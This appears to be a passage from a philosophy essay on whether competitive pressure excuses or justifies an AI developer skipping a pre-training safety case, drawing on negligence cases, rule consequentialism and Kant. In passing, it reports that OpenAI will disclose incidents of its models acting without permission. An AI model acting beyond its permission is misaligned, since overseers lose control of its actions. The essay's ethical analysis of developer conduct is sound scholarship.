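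But an AI company is not a gang, and Amodei believed that a careful developer would reduce the danger from the whole industry. If that belief was reasonable, A was not at fault for entering the race, though it could still be at fault for how it entered. If it borrowed so heavily, or promised investors such rapid growth, that a four-month delay would ruin it, it created much of the pressure itself.

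By these conditions, a developer that faces only ordinary commercial losses therefore does not have a full excuse. A developer close to collapse through no fault of its own might have a partial excuse, and would be less to blame than the rivals who defected first.

### Can a company be excused at all?

The excuse of duress makes allowance for human weakness in the face of fear, which a company does not feel. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can still be a responsible agent, because it has procedures for forming judgments and acting on them. If so, it can have other excuses. For example, a developer that trained a dangerous system because an outside laboratory had sent it forged test results might be blameless, even though training the system was a mistake.

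Contract law does protect companies from some kinds of pressure. In *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989), a small importer of basketware agreed to higher charges because its delivery company threatened to stop carrying its goods in the run-up to Christmas. An English court refused to enforce the charges. But the delivery company, which lost the case, had applied the pressure. The ruling did not allow the importer to pass its losses on to strangers, as A does if it saves time by endangering the public. Contract law also does not treat ordinary competition as improper pressure.

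People inside a company can have their own excuses. A junior engineer who approves an inadequate test because she would otherwise lose her job and her visa is less to blame than the executive who set the deadline. Directors may cite their duty to shareholders, but this excuse is weaker at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose.

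A company can also prepare for pressure in ways that a frightened person cannot. It can keep money in reserve, give its safety staff the power to stop a training run, and tell investors in advance that it will accept delays. This suggests that people should demand more firmness from a company than from an individual. Punishing a company also hurts employees and small shareholders, even if they had no say, which is a reason to choose penalties carefully but does not make the company's decision any less wrong.

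### What A would still owe

If A has only an excuse, it has still wronged the people it endangered, and they keep their claims against it. A justification does not always cancel such claims either. In the Minnesota case *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a private dock through a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. So even if A is right to go ahead without a safety case, it may have to compensate anyone its system hurts.

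The distinction matters more for outsiders. If A's decision were justified, a supplier could sell it chips for the training run with a clear conscience, and a regulator would have less reason to intervene. If A is only excused, the regulator should stop the run if it can, and A's employees may refuse to work on it. The supplier cannot share A's excuse, because only A faces collapse.

An excuse also lasts only as long as the pressure does, and someone who relies on one should try to escape that pressure. Someone threatened by a gang should go to the police as soon as it is safe. Similarly, A should press for rules that would bind B and C as well. OpenAI says it is doing something like this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws until Congress acted.

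A should also say what it has done, because people who do not know about the danger cannot protect themselves or seek compensation. In October 2026 Altman said OpenAI would disclose more incidents in which its models had acted without permission, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Disclosing an incident afterwards is easier than announcing a skipped precaution in advance, when regulators and customers could still object.

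### The tugboats without radios

A might use neither defence and instead deny that it was careless, arguing that its safeguards were as good as everyone else's. American courts dealt with a similar argument in a case about two tugboats.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The government had broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither forecast because their owner had not supplied radios and the crews' own sets were not working.

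In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), a case in the Southern District of New York, the owners of a coal cargo argued that the tugs were unfit for the voyage because they lacked working radios. The tugs' owner replied that the weather had looked fine until the tugs were far past shelter. He lost and appealed to the Second Circuit, where one issue was whether it mattered that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

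In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit wrote that common practice in a trade did not settle the case. Such practice is usually reasonable, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand used "excuse" in its everyday sense. In Austin's terms, he was rejecting a justification, because the owner claimed to have been careful enough.

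Hand could have decided the case on narrower grounds. By his account there was no custom, because one company supplied radios and the others left that to their crews. He wrote that "when some have thought a device necessary", a court can at least say that they were right. But later courts have adopted his broader statement. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple test for glaucoma, although their profession did not require it at that age. Judges are still cautious, and in 1996 a federal appeals court warned against finding, without good reason, that a whole trade had fallen behind.

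The case also involved more than one careless party. The barges leaked and their pumps failed, and Hand thought they would probably have survived the gale if they had been sound. The court still held each tug liable to the owners of the coal, jointly with its barge. Similarly, if A's and B's systems together caused a disaster, B's carelessness might reduce A's share of the damages but would not show that A had been careful.

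### What a court might expect of A

If someone sued A over its safeguards, A could cite B's and C's practices as evidence of what was reasonable, but that evidence would not decide the case. A rival with better safeguards would hurt A's defence. According to Kanchwala, Altman said that OpenAI now writes explicit safety cases before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) runs that it expects to make its models significantly more capable. A lawyer could use that against a developer that writes no safety cases. A company that takes a precaution alone may therefore raise the standard that courts apply to its rivals.

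A safety case differs from a radio in ways that would help A. By 1932 a tug could carry a reliable radio cheaply, but a safety case is expensive and experts disagree about how much it can prove. The coal owners could also show that a radio would have saved the barges, because other tows had taken shelter and the master of the *Montrose* said he would have too. Someone suing A would have to show that a safety case would have found the flaw that caused the harm.

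In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. To use made-up figures, suppose a safety case would cost $2 billion in wages and idle computers and make a $5 trillion disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely. That reduction is worth $5 billion, so a developer would be negligent to skip the safety case.

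Now suppose that B and C have skipped theirs, so A would also lose $6 billion in business to them during the delay. If that loss counts, the burden rises to $8 billion and A is no longer careless. But B and C gain much of that $6 billion, and most of A's customers still get an AI system. An economist who counts everyone's gains and losses would therefore exclude most of A's loss, and A would still be careless. The formula does not specify whose losses to count, so a court could reach either answer.

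American courts have not clearly settled what reasonable care requires of a company that trains frontier models. The best-known lawsuits concern chatbots. In one, a 14-year-old boy had used Character.AI's chatbot heavily before he killed himself, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product-liability claims against the company to proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careful enough.

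OpenAI faces similar lawsuits from people who blame ChatGPT for worsening users' delusions or suicidal thinking, ThePrint reported in August. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who sued in August 2025 after his suicide, allege that the company cut short a model's safety testing to launch a day ahead of Google. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Competition is part of the parents' accusation because it would explain why a company ignored a known danger.

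Recent statutes mostly do not set a general standard of care. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer whose framework contains a competitor clause might therefore weaken its safeguards by following that clause without breaking this law. An earlier California bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A separate California law, in force since the same month as the Act, bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

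The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, people injured by a defective product do not have to prove that the maker was careless, so showing that its rivals were no better will help a developer less than it would in a negligence case.

A legislature could also move the law in the opposite direction by making developers liable only for harm they caused recklessly or on purpose. The owner of the tugboats might have won under such a rule, because Hand found only that he had taken too little care. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with treating competitive pressure as an excuse, since a company with only an excuse still owes its victims compensation.

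### Does pressure make a lower standard right?

Some people believe that competition can make it right to take fewer precautions. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Bessent was justifying going ahead as a way to avoid a greater evil, even though "can't" sounds like an excuse.

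Taken literally, Bessent's argument would permit any risk, including a high chance that American companies lose control of their own systems. Anyone arguing from necessity has to compare that danger with the danger of China taking the lead. His argument also gives little reason for A to match its American rivals, since A's four-month delay does not put China in the lead while those rivals continue.

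Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more limited case for speed that month, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. That could justify speed if the new models were safer than the ones they had to stop. But Pachocki warned that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness", using "excuse" to mean a pretext.

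TechCrunch's *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked OpenAI's competitor clause to growing pressure on companies to release models quickly. That pressure may explain why OpenAI wanted the clause, but it does not justify using it. The justification would have to come from OpenAI's condition that adjusting its safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

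Altman appeared to reject competitive pressure as a justification for weaker safety in the September 2026 statement that Kanchwala reports. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that such pressure should not make models advance faster than companies can align and monitor them. If OpenAI keeps to this, it cannot defend a reckless training run by pointing to Anthropic or Google. But Altman specified American pressure, so he may view pressure from China differently, and he and Bessent may not disagree.

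Altman's statement about "recklessness" also rules out less than it seems to. The Model Penal Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. On that definition, no pressure can justify recklessness, because a risk that the pressure justified would not be reckless. Someone who agrees with Altman can therefore still think competition justifies a good deal of risk. His statement also doesn't cover ordinary carelessness, such as failing to notice a danger that a reasonable developer would have found.

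The second half of Altman's sentence is more demanding, because outsiders could in principle check whether a company's alignment and monitoring are keeping up with its models' capabilities, though he did not say how to measure this. On 30 November he went further and called for limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, but still said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. The joke is a little unfair because Altman cannot slow down his rivals, but he does decide what OpenAI trains.

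In October, Altman also argued, without mentioning rivals, that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacking because AI's benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). If he is right about a particular risk, OpenAI would be justified in taking it even without competitors. But the people who bear the risk are not always the ones who benefit, and a company that could spend four more months on safety and still keep most of the benefits would have to explain why it did not.

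## Do the rules best for everyone still bind when many break them?

A might also question the rule it broke. "Complete a safety case before training" may be the best rule for an industry where everyone follows it, but A competes with two developers that don't. This is a familiar problem for rule consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

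Act consequentialism, the main rival to rule consequentialism, judges each act by its own results, so an act consequentialist has to approve of a lie that does slightly more good than the truth. A rule consequentialist can still condemn that lie, because life goes better where nearly everyone accepts a rule against lying.

### Hooker's version

The philosopher Brad Hooker set out a leading modern version of rule-consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) and answers the charge that it is utopian in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (2026). Under his formula, which Holly Smith quotes in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, an act is wrong if it breaks the code "whose internalization by the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" has the greatest expected value for people's well-being, with some priority for the worst off. If two codes tie,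 the one closer to conventional morality applies.

People who have internalised a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and resent others who do, though they may still give in to temptation. Hooker counts the burden of teaching the code as well as the benefits of having it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), a demanding code would do five units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But teaching the demanding code would take away seven units of good, compared with one for the simple code, so the simple code is better by one unit overall.

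By an "overwhelming majority" Hooker means about 90%. If he assumed that everyone accepted the code, it would leave out rules about punishing criminals or dealing with cheats, because nobody would need them. If he assumed a much lower figure, he would lose the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, admit that these considerations do not single out 90%, but they think this hardly matters unless that figure selects implausible rules.

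The code they describe is mostly familiar. It forbids injuring others, stealing and breaking promises, and it requires people to help others until their sacrifices, added up over their whole lives, are significant. It also requires people to prevent disasters, up to a similar limit, even if that means breaking another rule.

### The pacifist's problem

Derek Parfit used pacifism to illustrate the main objection, in a passage that Abelard Podgorski discusses in *Wouldn’t it be Nice?* If everyone followed the rule "Never use violence", the world would be peaceful. But some people are violent, and a person who follows the rule cannot defend anyone against them.

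The obvious repair is "Never use violence unless someone else does first, and then defend yourself and others." If everyone complies, nobody is violent first, so this rule has exactly the same results as pacifism. So does "Never use violence unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can." Judging rules only by their results under full compliance therefore gives no reason to prefer the sensible exception to the monstrous one. It also gives no reason to prefer "Never skip a safety case unless rivals do" to "Never skip a safety case unless rivals do, and then abandon every other precaution too."

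The objection is stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. A developer that stops work altogether while careless rivals continue may resemble the lone pacifist, but one that completes a safety case and then continues its work does not, because its own system is safer whatever its rivals do.

### Two rules for ten developers

Consider two candidate rules for A:

- **The strict rule:** never train past the danger threshold without a safety case.
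- **The conditional rule:** never do so unless a rival already has.

We can compare the rules at different levels of acceptance using an invented industry of ten developers. As in an earlier example, only the first developer to finish can cause a disaster, and the risk is 5% if it has completed a safety case and 15% if it has not. A developer that skips the safety case is twice as likely to finish first as one that completes it. Each safety case also delays products and reduces the developer's influence, a loss equivalent to 0.6 percentage points of risk. Developers that do not accept the rule always skip the safety case, and do so early enough for the others to notice.

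If *k* developers follow the strict rule, the chance that one of them finishes first is *k*/(20 − *k*). Under the conditional rule, one defector releases everyone else from the safety work, so all ten skip it unless all ten accept the rule. The last two columns add the cost of the safety cases to the risk, and lower totals are better.

| Developers that accept the rule | Risk under the strict rule | Total under the strict rule | Total under the conditional rule |
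|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 9 | 6.8% | 12.2 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 11.7% | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 13.2% | 15.04 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 14.5% | 15.07 | 15.0 |

The strict rule is better when between four and nine developers accept it. When only one, two or three do, the strict rule still produces less danger, but the conditional rule is slightly better overall. This is only because it spares the careful developers from making safety cases whose small benefit doesn't justify the effort.

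Under Hooker's theory, the strict rule would be the right one, since at 90% acceptance one careless developer is enough to make the conditional rule useless. But it can matter a great deal who rejects a rule, and the acceptance rate doesn't show this. Podgorski points out that a rule requiring the richest tenth of people to give away half their income would achieve very little if the 10% who rejected it were the rich. Likewise, if the one careless developer is far ahead of the other nine, the safety cases those nine produce will do much less good than the table shows. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions*, treats the acceptance rate as only one of several assumptions behind an ideal code, alongside how people will teach and enforce the rules and how far the future will resemble the present.

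### Averaging over every level

Michael Ridge objected that nothing as important as morality should depend on an arbitrary figure like 90%. In his variable-rate version, the right rules are those with the best average results across every level of acceptance, from nobody to everybody. For the ten developers, the strict rule averages about 14.0 and the conditional rule about 14.6, so the strict rule is also the right one under Ridge's method.

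However, an average can mislead. Hooker and Fletcher imagine one code that scores 100 whether 1%, 50% or 100% of people accept it, and another that scores 323 if everyone accepts it but −10 at 1% and 50%. The second has the higher average, 101 against 100, but would be a terrible choice for a society where half the people rejected it. They add that comparing even three codes at every whole percentage would take more than 300 calculations.

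They also object that Ridge's theory would probably demand too much of people who are nearly alone in accepting good rules. Each person can do a little when most people help the needy, but when almost nobody does, the best rule might require enormous sacrifices from the few who care. Hooker avoids this result because his rule about helping limits the sacrifice it requires. Under Ridge's approach, B and C's carelessness could greatly increase A's obligations.

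Smith considers judging each code at the level of acceptance where it produces the best results, since the people who teach a code can influence how many accept it. The two rules here would tie on that test, because each produces its highest total when all ten developers accept it, and those totals are identical. Parfit preferred rules that produce the best results of any rule at every level of acceptance, but neither of these does.

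### Rules with built-in conditions

A better condition could combine the strengths of both rules. In the invented industry, the ideal rule is "Never skip a safety case unless at least seven rivals already have." It requires safety cases when, and only when, they are worth doing. But nobody could confidently calculate the corresponding threshold for the real industry.

Hooker accepts some conditions of this kind. He discusses a river that stays healthy only if at least 90% of the factories along it dispose of their waste elsewhere. If most of them already pollute it, one more factory that pays to burn its waste achieves nothing, and he thinks it would be unfair to require it to. Hooker and Fletcher add an exception to discourage free-riding, under which nobody has to be kind to people, or make sacrifices for them, unless those people would do the same in return. That exception lets A stop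 making sacrifices for B and C, but not for the people who live near the data centres, who have not refused A anything.

Smith found a deeper problem with such conditions. In her version of the case, three factories share a river that can absorb waste from only one of them. The rule is that a factory should burn its waste if exactly one of the others is polluting. Otherwise it should pollute, because the river can either absorb the waste or is already ruined. All three factories follow this rule if one pollutes and two burn, which keeps the river healthy. But they also follow it if all three pollute, because each faces two other polluters. Universal acceptance of the rule could therefore lead to either outcome, so a theory that ranks rules by what would happen if everyone accepted them cannot rank this one. Smith considers the problem fatal to Hooker's theory, Ridge's and her own alternative.

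The word "already" partly protects the conditional rule for A from this problem, because the first developer to skip a safety case breaks the rule. But once every developer has trained one system without a safety case, each can truthfully say that its rivals already have, and all of them could keep skipping safety cases forever without breaking the rule again. To prevent this, the exception would have to expire, for example by applying only while a rival was training an untested system.

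Developers can also trigger the exception by mistake. Suppose all ten accept the conditional rule, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has skipped its safety case. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That developer then skips its own safety case, so the exception now applies to the other nine. All ten can therefore end up skipping their safety cases even though they all sincerely accept the rule. Under the strict rule, a developer that made the same mistake would still have to complete its safety case.

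Developers also have a motive to think the worst of their rivals, and the conditional rule rewards them for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns more generally that when a rule has exceptions, people are tempted to convince themselves that one applies, and others become less confident that the rule will protect them. OpenAI's competitor clause only partly guards against this, because the company itself decides whether it has confirmed a rival's conduct.

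The best argument for the conditional rule is that it may deter defection. A developer that knows everyone else will match it cannot gain a lead by skipping its safety case. In the table, the total with nine accepting developers is 12.2 under the strict rule and 15 under the conditional one. If the threat of matching persuades the tenth developer to comply, the total falls to 11. The conditional rule is better on average if the threat works more than about 70% of the time. When the threat fails, though, the other nine carry it out by exposing the public to more danger.

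### When the disaster rule applies

Hooker includes a rule about preventing disasters so that his theory doesn't require anyone to follow a good rule when doing so would lead to catastrophe. The pacifist could then fight to stop a massacre. The rule applies only when much more is at stake than usual, so it does not allow people to break promises or steal whenever that would do slightly more good. If every option is a disaster, the rule requires people to prevent the bigger one.

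Suppose B and C are about to finish, and completing a safety case would leave A with no chance of being first. The risk of disaster would then be 15%. If A skips the safety case, it has a 50% chance of being first, and its system carries a 6% risk because A has better safeguards than its rivals. The total risk falls to 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 15%, or 10.5%. If the disaster would kill a million people, skipping the safety case saves 45,000 lives on average, so under the disaster rule A should continue without it.

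That conclusion depends on the 6% figure, which A has not established because it has no safety case. If the true figure is 15%, A gains nothing by continuing, and if it is 20%, A makes the world more dangerous. A developer that invokes the disaster rule to skip its safety case therefore needs unusually good evidence for its estimate from another source.

The disaster rule can also require A to stop when the strict rule would let it train. If every system brings its own risk of disaster, A's system may add several percentage points to the total risk even with a completed safety case. The disaster rule then counts against any training by A, unless A's work protects people in some other way. It would also require A to stop if a pause was likely to make B and C pause too.

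Because of the limit on self-sacrifice, A may not have to spend more on preventing B's disaster if A is close to bankruptcy. But Hooker and Fletcher put no such limit on the rule against injuring others, so A cannot use its finances to justify causing a disaster of its own.

Critics complain that "disaster" is vague. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Fiona Woollard thinks the theory can admit the vagueness without being weaker for it. That may be right for everyday promises, where most cases are clearly on one side of the line. With AI, the stakes are so high that small differences in risk can look disastrous. If an accident could kill a million people, a difference of half a percentage point in its probability amounts to 5,000 lives on average. A rule with an exception for every difference of that size would rarely constrain a developer,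 and Hooker's theory would give A almost the same advice as act consequentialism.

### Cooperating with whoever cooperates

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan looked for a theory that would work however many people followed it. He called a theory adaptable if the people who follow it always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

He tested theories on a case in which two people, Whiff and Poof, must each decide whether to push a button. If both push, the result is worth 10 units. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth nothing. Two developers deciding whether to pause might face a similar choice, where the best outcome is that both pause and the worst is that only one does.

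Act consequentialism allows the best outcome here but does not guarantee it. If neither pushes, each does the best they can given what the other does, but they get 6 instead of 10. The rule "Push" guarantees 10 if both follow it, but leaves Whiff pushing uselessly if Poof refuses. "Push if the other does" fits both situations, but Whiff and Poof can both obey it by doing nothing. Regan proved that no theory can be adaptable if it tells people only which act to perform. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) explains that such theories treat people as choosing between outward acts, whatever their motives.

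His own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, also tells people how to decide. Each person should:

1. be willing to take part in a joint effort to produce the best results;
2. find out who else is willing and understands the situation;
3. work out what everyone else will do;
4. identify the best plan for the willing group, given what the others will do;
5. carry out their own part of that plan.

Suppose B skipped its safety case only because it expected A to skip its own, while C would race whatever happened. On Regan's theory, A should seek cooperation with B rather than C. A and B might share their safety research so that both could finish in two months and stay close to C. If neither B nor C will cooperate, A should act alone and do whatever has the best results.

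Most of the difficulty is in identifying who is willing to cooperate. In one of Regan's examples, Whiff correctly sees that Poof wants to cooperate and pushes, but Poof misunderstands the plan and doesn't push. A would therefore need to know that B had reached the right conclusions, as well as that B wanted to cooperate. The opposite mistake is also possible. If A and B each wrongly conclude that the other is unwilling, both will race although both would rather have cooperated. Outside evaluators could reduce both kinds of error. Regan says that he is concerned more with theory than practice.

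His theory also loses what made rule consequentialism attractive. If nobody else will cooperate, his theory becomes act consequentialism, so A could skip its safety case for even the slightest gain in expected results. Hooker would allow A to skip it only to prevent a disaster.

### Should distant worlds count?

Podgorski thinks Hooker, Ridge and others mistake the cause of the pacifist's problem. They assume the simple theory fails because it judges acts by an unrealistically good world, so their repairs use less perfect worlds. He thinks it fails because it judges people's acts by worlds they cannot bring about, perfect or not.

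He shows this with imaginary devices he calls utility landmines. One brings endless benefits if everyone accepts the rule "Do a jumping jack at noon every day." Another destroys the world if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while others reject the rule. Following the rule in a world like ours would therefore be catastrophic, despite the benefits of universal acceptance. Hooker's version has the same problem if the benefits arrive at exactly 90% acceptance, and the benefits can dominate Ridge's average if they arrive at every level above 80%.

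Hooker could reply that his disaster rule forbids the jumping jack. Podgorski answers that the benefits might come only if people accepted the jumping-jack rule without exceptions. A code with a disaster exception would then score worse.

More realistic cases have the same structure. Suppose governments would sign a safety treaty if nine developers in ten refused on principle to train without a safety case. The treaty then counts heavily in favour of this strict rule when the rule is judged at Hooker's 90% acceptance level. But if only three of the ten accept the rule, governments will not sign, and it is hard to see why a treaty that will never exist should affect what those three ought to do.

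Podgorski argues that rule consequentialists cannot solve the problem of distant worlds by giving more weight to the actual one. If actual results can always overrule the ideal code, the theory becomes act consequentialism in practice. If they can't always overrule it, the theory can still lead people to do terrible things in this world because of what would happen in distant ones.

How much this matters to A depends on how much worse it would be to follow the strict rule. In the invented industry, when three developers accept the rule, following it is worse by only 0.04 points, which few people would call a good reason to abandon it. The objection is more serious when following the rule would do real harm, though short of a disaster.

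Podgorski does not object to using distant worlds to judge laws and institutions. A legislature can reasonably ask what would happen if all developers completed safety cases, because it can compel them to. A cannot compel its rivals, so the strict rule might be the best law for the industry without settling what A should do before that law exists. Podgorski suspects that his objection also applies to Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle.

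## What does Kantian ethics require when others break the rules?

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, did not choose moral rules by their results. He thought reason itself issues commands that bind people whatever they want and whatever obedience costs them. He called the highest of these the categorical imperative and stated it in several ways that he believed to be equivalent:

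- Act only on a maxim that you could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, including the purpose. This is the universal law formula.
- Treat humanity, in yourself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. This is the humanity formula.
- Act as a lawmaking member of a kingdom of ends, an ideal community whose members all treat one another in this way.

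### Acting without assurance

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant considers someone who lives by the laws of a kingdom of ends but cannot count on others to do the same. He says the law "remains in full force, because it commands categorically". Judging by this passage alone, B and C's defection does not change A's obligations.

Kant was equally strict in a notorious essay of 1797, which argues that you may not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend, his intended victim, is at home. If you say your friend is out, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your knowing, the murderer may meet him in the street and kill him. You could then justly be accused of causing his death, whereas if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

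Christine Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) explains the Kantian idea that people who deal honestly with others answer only for their own part in what happens, while a liar tries to control the outcome and so becomes responsible for it. On this view, if A completes its safety case and B's system then causes a disaster, the disaster is B's doing. If A skips the safety case to beat B and A's own system causes the disaster, A cannot shift the blame to B, even if A's forecast was reasonable.

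Yet in the *Doctrine of Right*, published the same year, Kant says that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone unless that person gives equal assurance of doing the same. He adds that nobody has to wait until the other person has robbed them.

Hobbes excused people from restraint because restraint could get them killed. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Arthur Ripstein (2009) argues that Kant was concerned with freedom rather than survival. Suppose a man and a woman are neighbours in a place without courts, and he has guard dogs and weapons, so he can take her belongings without fearing for his own. If she still had to respect his property, she would be serving his purposes while he ignored hers, and Kant thinks people should not let others treat them as a mere means. She may leave his things alone out of kindness, but he has no right to make her do so.

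Kant's two positions are compatible because the rule about assurance is narrow. Ripstein points out that it covers only rights that people acquire, such as property and claims under contracts. People have a right to their own bodies from birth, and others may not interfere with their bodies except in self-defence, even where there are no courts. The rule also concerns only what people can force one another to do, so it leaves room for ethical duties that nobody can enforce. A safety case protects lives rather than B's and C's possessions, so A owes it even without assurance from them.

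Kant also imposes a duty to end the lawless condition in which the permission arises. People who fight over possessions there "do each other no wrong", but they do "wrong in the highest degree" by choosing to stay in it. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant calls forming a state "an absolute and primary duty" for people who cannot avoid influencing one another. Capps and Rivers (2024) add in *The Postulate of Public Right* that people owe this duty to each other and may force each other to fulfil it. Property claims have some force even before there is a state. In *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an English translation of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that without such provisional rights, people would have no obligation to form one.

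A, B and C already live under a state, but it may have no law about how much safety work a training run requires. Ripstein argues that a duty of care cannot just mean taking as much care as one thinks is enough, because other people's rights would then depend on one's own judgement. People therefore need a common standard and someone with the authority to apply it to everyone. By this reasoning, a developer that says it cannot hold back without assurance has a duty to press for a law that would provide it.

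Kant's argument applies more directly to rival countries, which have no government above them. But Capps and Rivers read him as favouring a loose confederation rather than a world state, and Ripstein notes that Kant lets a state leave an alliance that endangers it. So even the kind of treaty Kant had in mind would give the United States and China only limited assurance about each other's AI projects.

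### Testing "I will skip safeguards when my rivals do"

On Korsgaard's practical interpretation of the universal law formula, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. Kant's example is borrowing money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get a loan by making one.

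"I will skip safeguards when my rivals do" does not state a purpose, so it is not yet a complete maxim. The result of the test depends on what A is trying to achieve:

| A's maxim | If every developer acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the safety case to get ahead of rivals | Everyone skips it and nobody gets ahead | Fails |
| Skip it when rivals do, to avoid falling behind | Nobody falls behind | Passes |
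| Skip it when rivals do, so that a careful developer finishes first | No careful developer may be left | Probably fails |
| Skip it when rivals do, and tell the public it is complete | The public stops believing developers | Fails |

The third maxim could pass if A had other safeguards that kept its system safer than its rivals' even without a safety case. But then A would need evidence that those safeguards were good enough.

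The second maxim is the most natural description of matching, and it easily passes the practical test. Nobody falls behind if all developers complete their safety cases or if none do. This is worrying because the maxim endangers people outside the industry, and the test does not detect that danger. The test has a more general weakness with violence, since killing a rival for a job removes that rival no matter how many other people do the same.

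Kant's second test is whether a person could rationally will to live in a world where everyone acted on the maxim. A's chief executive flies in aircraft and takes medicines made by companies with competitors of their own. If every company dropped its safety work when its competitors did, her life would depend on the least careful company in each industry. She can hardly will that, since she needs to be alive to achieve anything else she wants.

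This gives the right answer but may make the duty too weak. As Korsgaard explains, maxims that fail only the second test violate what Kant calls imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave people some choice about how much to do. A duty not to endanger people's lives should leave much less choice.

A might also try to pass the first test by adding details to its maxim. "I will skip my safety case when exactly two rivals have skipped theirs and I am four months behind" would apply so rarely that little would change if everyone adopted it. A Kantian can reply that a maxim is the principle A really acts on, so it should not include details that made no difference to the decision. If A would not go back to completing safety cases as soon as B and C did, their conduct probably made no difference to its decision and was a pretext for getting ahead.

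Kant also suggests checking whether a person could announce the maxim without defeating its purpose. A policy of matching rivals can pass this test, as OpenAI showed by publishing its competitor clause. But Kant warned in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a maxim may pass and still be wrong, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their intentions. If a developer can announce that it will skip a safety case, that may be only because the people at risk cannot stop it.

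### An ideal and a minimum

Korsgaard argues that Kant's formulas give different answers about whether you may lie to the murderer at the door. On her reading, the universal law formula permits the lie because the murderer assumes you do not know who he is, so he would still believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. His own deception therefore removes the protection the formula usually gives.

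The humanity formula forbids every lie. People cannot agree to what someone is doing to them unless they know what it is and have some power to stop it. Deception takes away the knowledge and coercion takes away the power, so Korsgaard considers them the most basic ways of wronging someone.

She proposes a two-level theory modelled on Rawls's distinction between ideal and nonideal theory. The humanity formula and the kingdom of ends set the ideal for ordinary life. Where living up to that ideal would make someone "a tool of evil", it becomes a goal to work towards, and they may lie or use force to resist. Even then, the universal law formula applies as a minimum, so nobody may do something that others in the same circumstances could not also do. Kant already thought this way about war, since he allowed a country to defend itself but wanted it to fight under rules that kept lasting peace as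 the goal.

Korsgaard's exception differs from the one for disasters that Hooker adds to rule consequentialism. She objects that if very bad consequences can justify breaking a rule, it is hard to explain why slightly bad ones cannot. Hers depends on what kind of situation someone is in, not just on how much harm is at stake. She also thinks it explains why people may rightly regret a justified lie.

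Suppose B promises to complete its safety case just to get A to wait, and then secretly starts training. B is using A's honesty as a tool, so A may resist by misleading B about A's plans. In his lectures on ethics, Kant allowed that such a lie could be "a weapon of defense".

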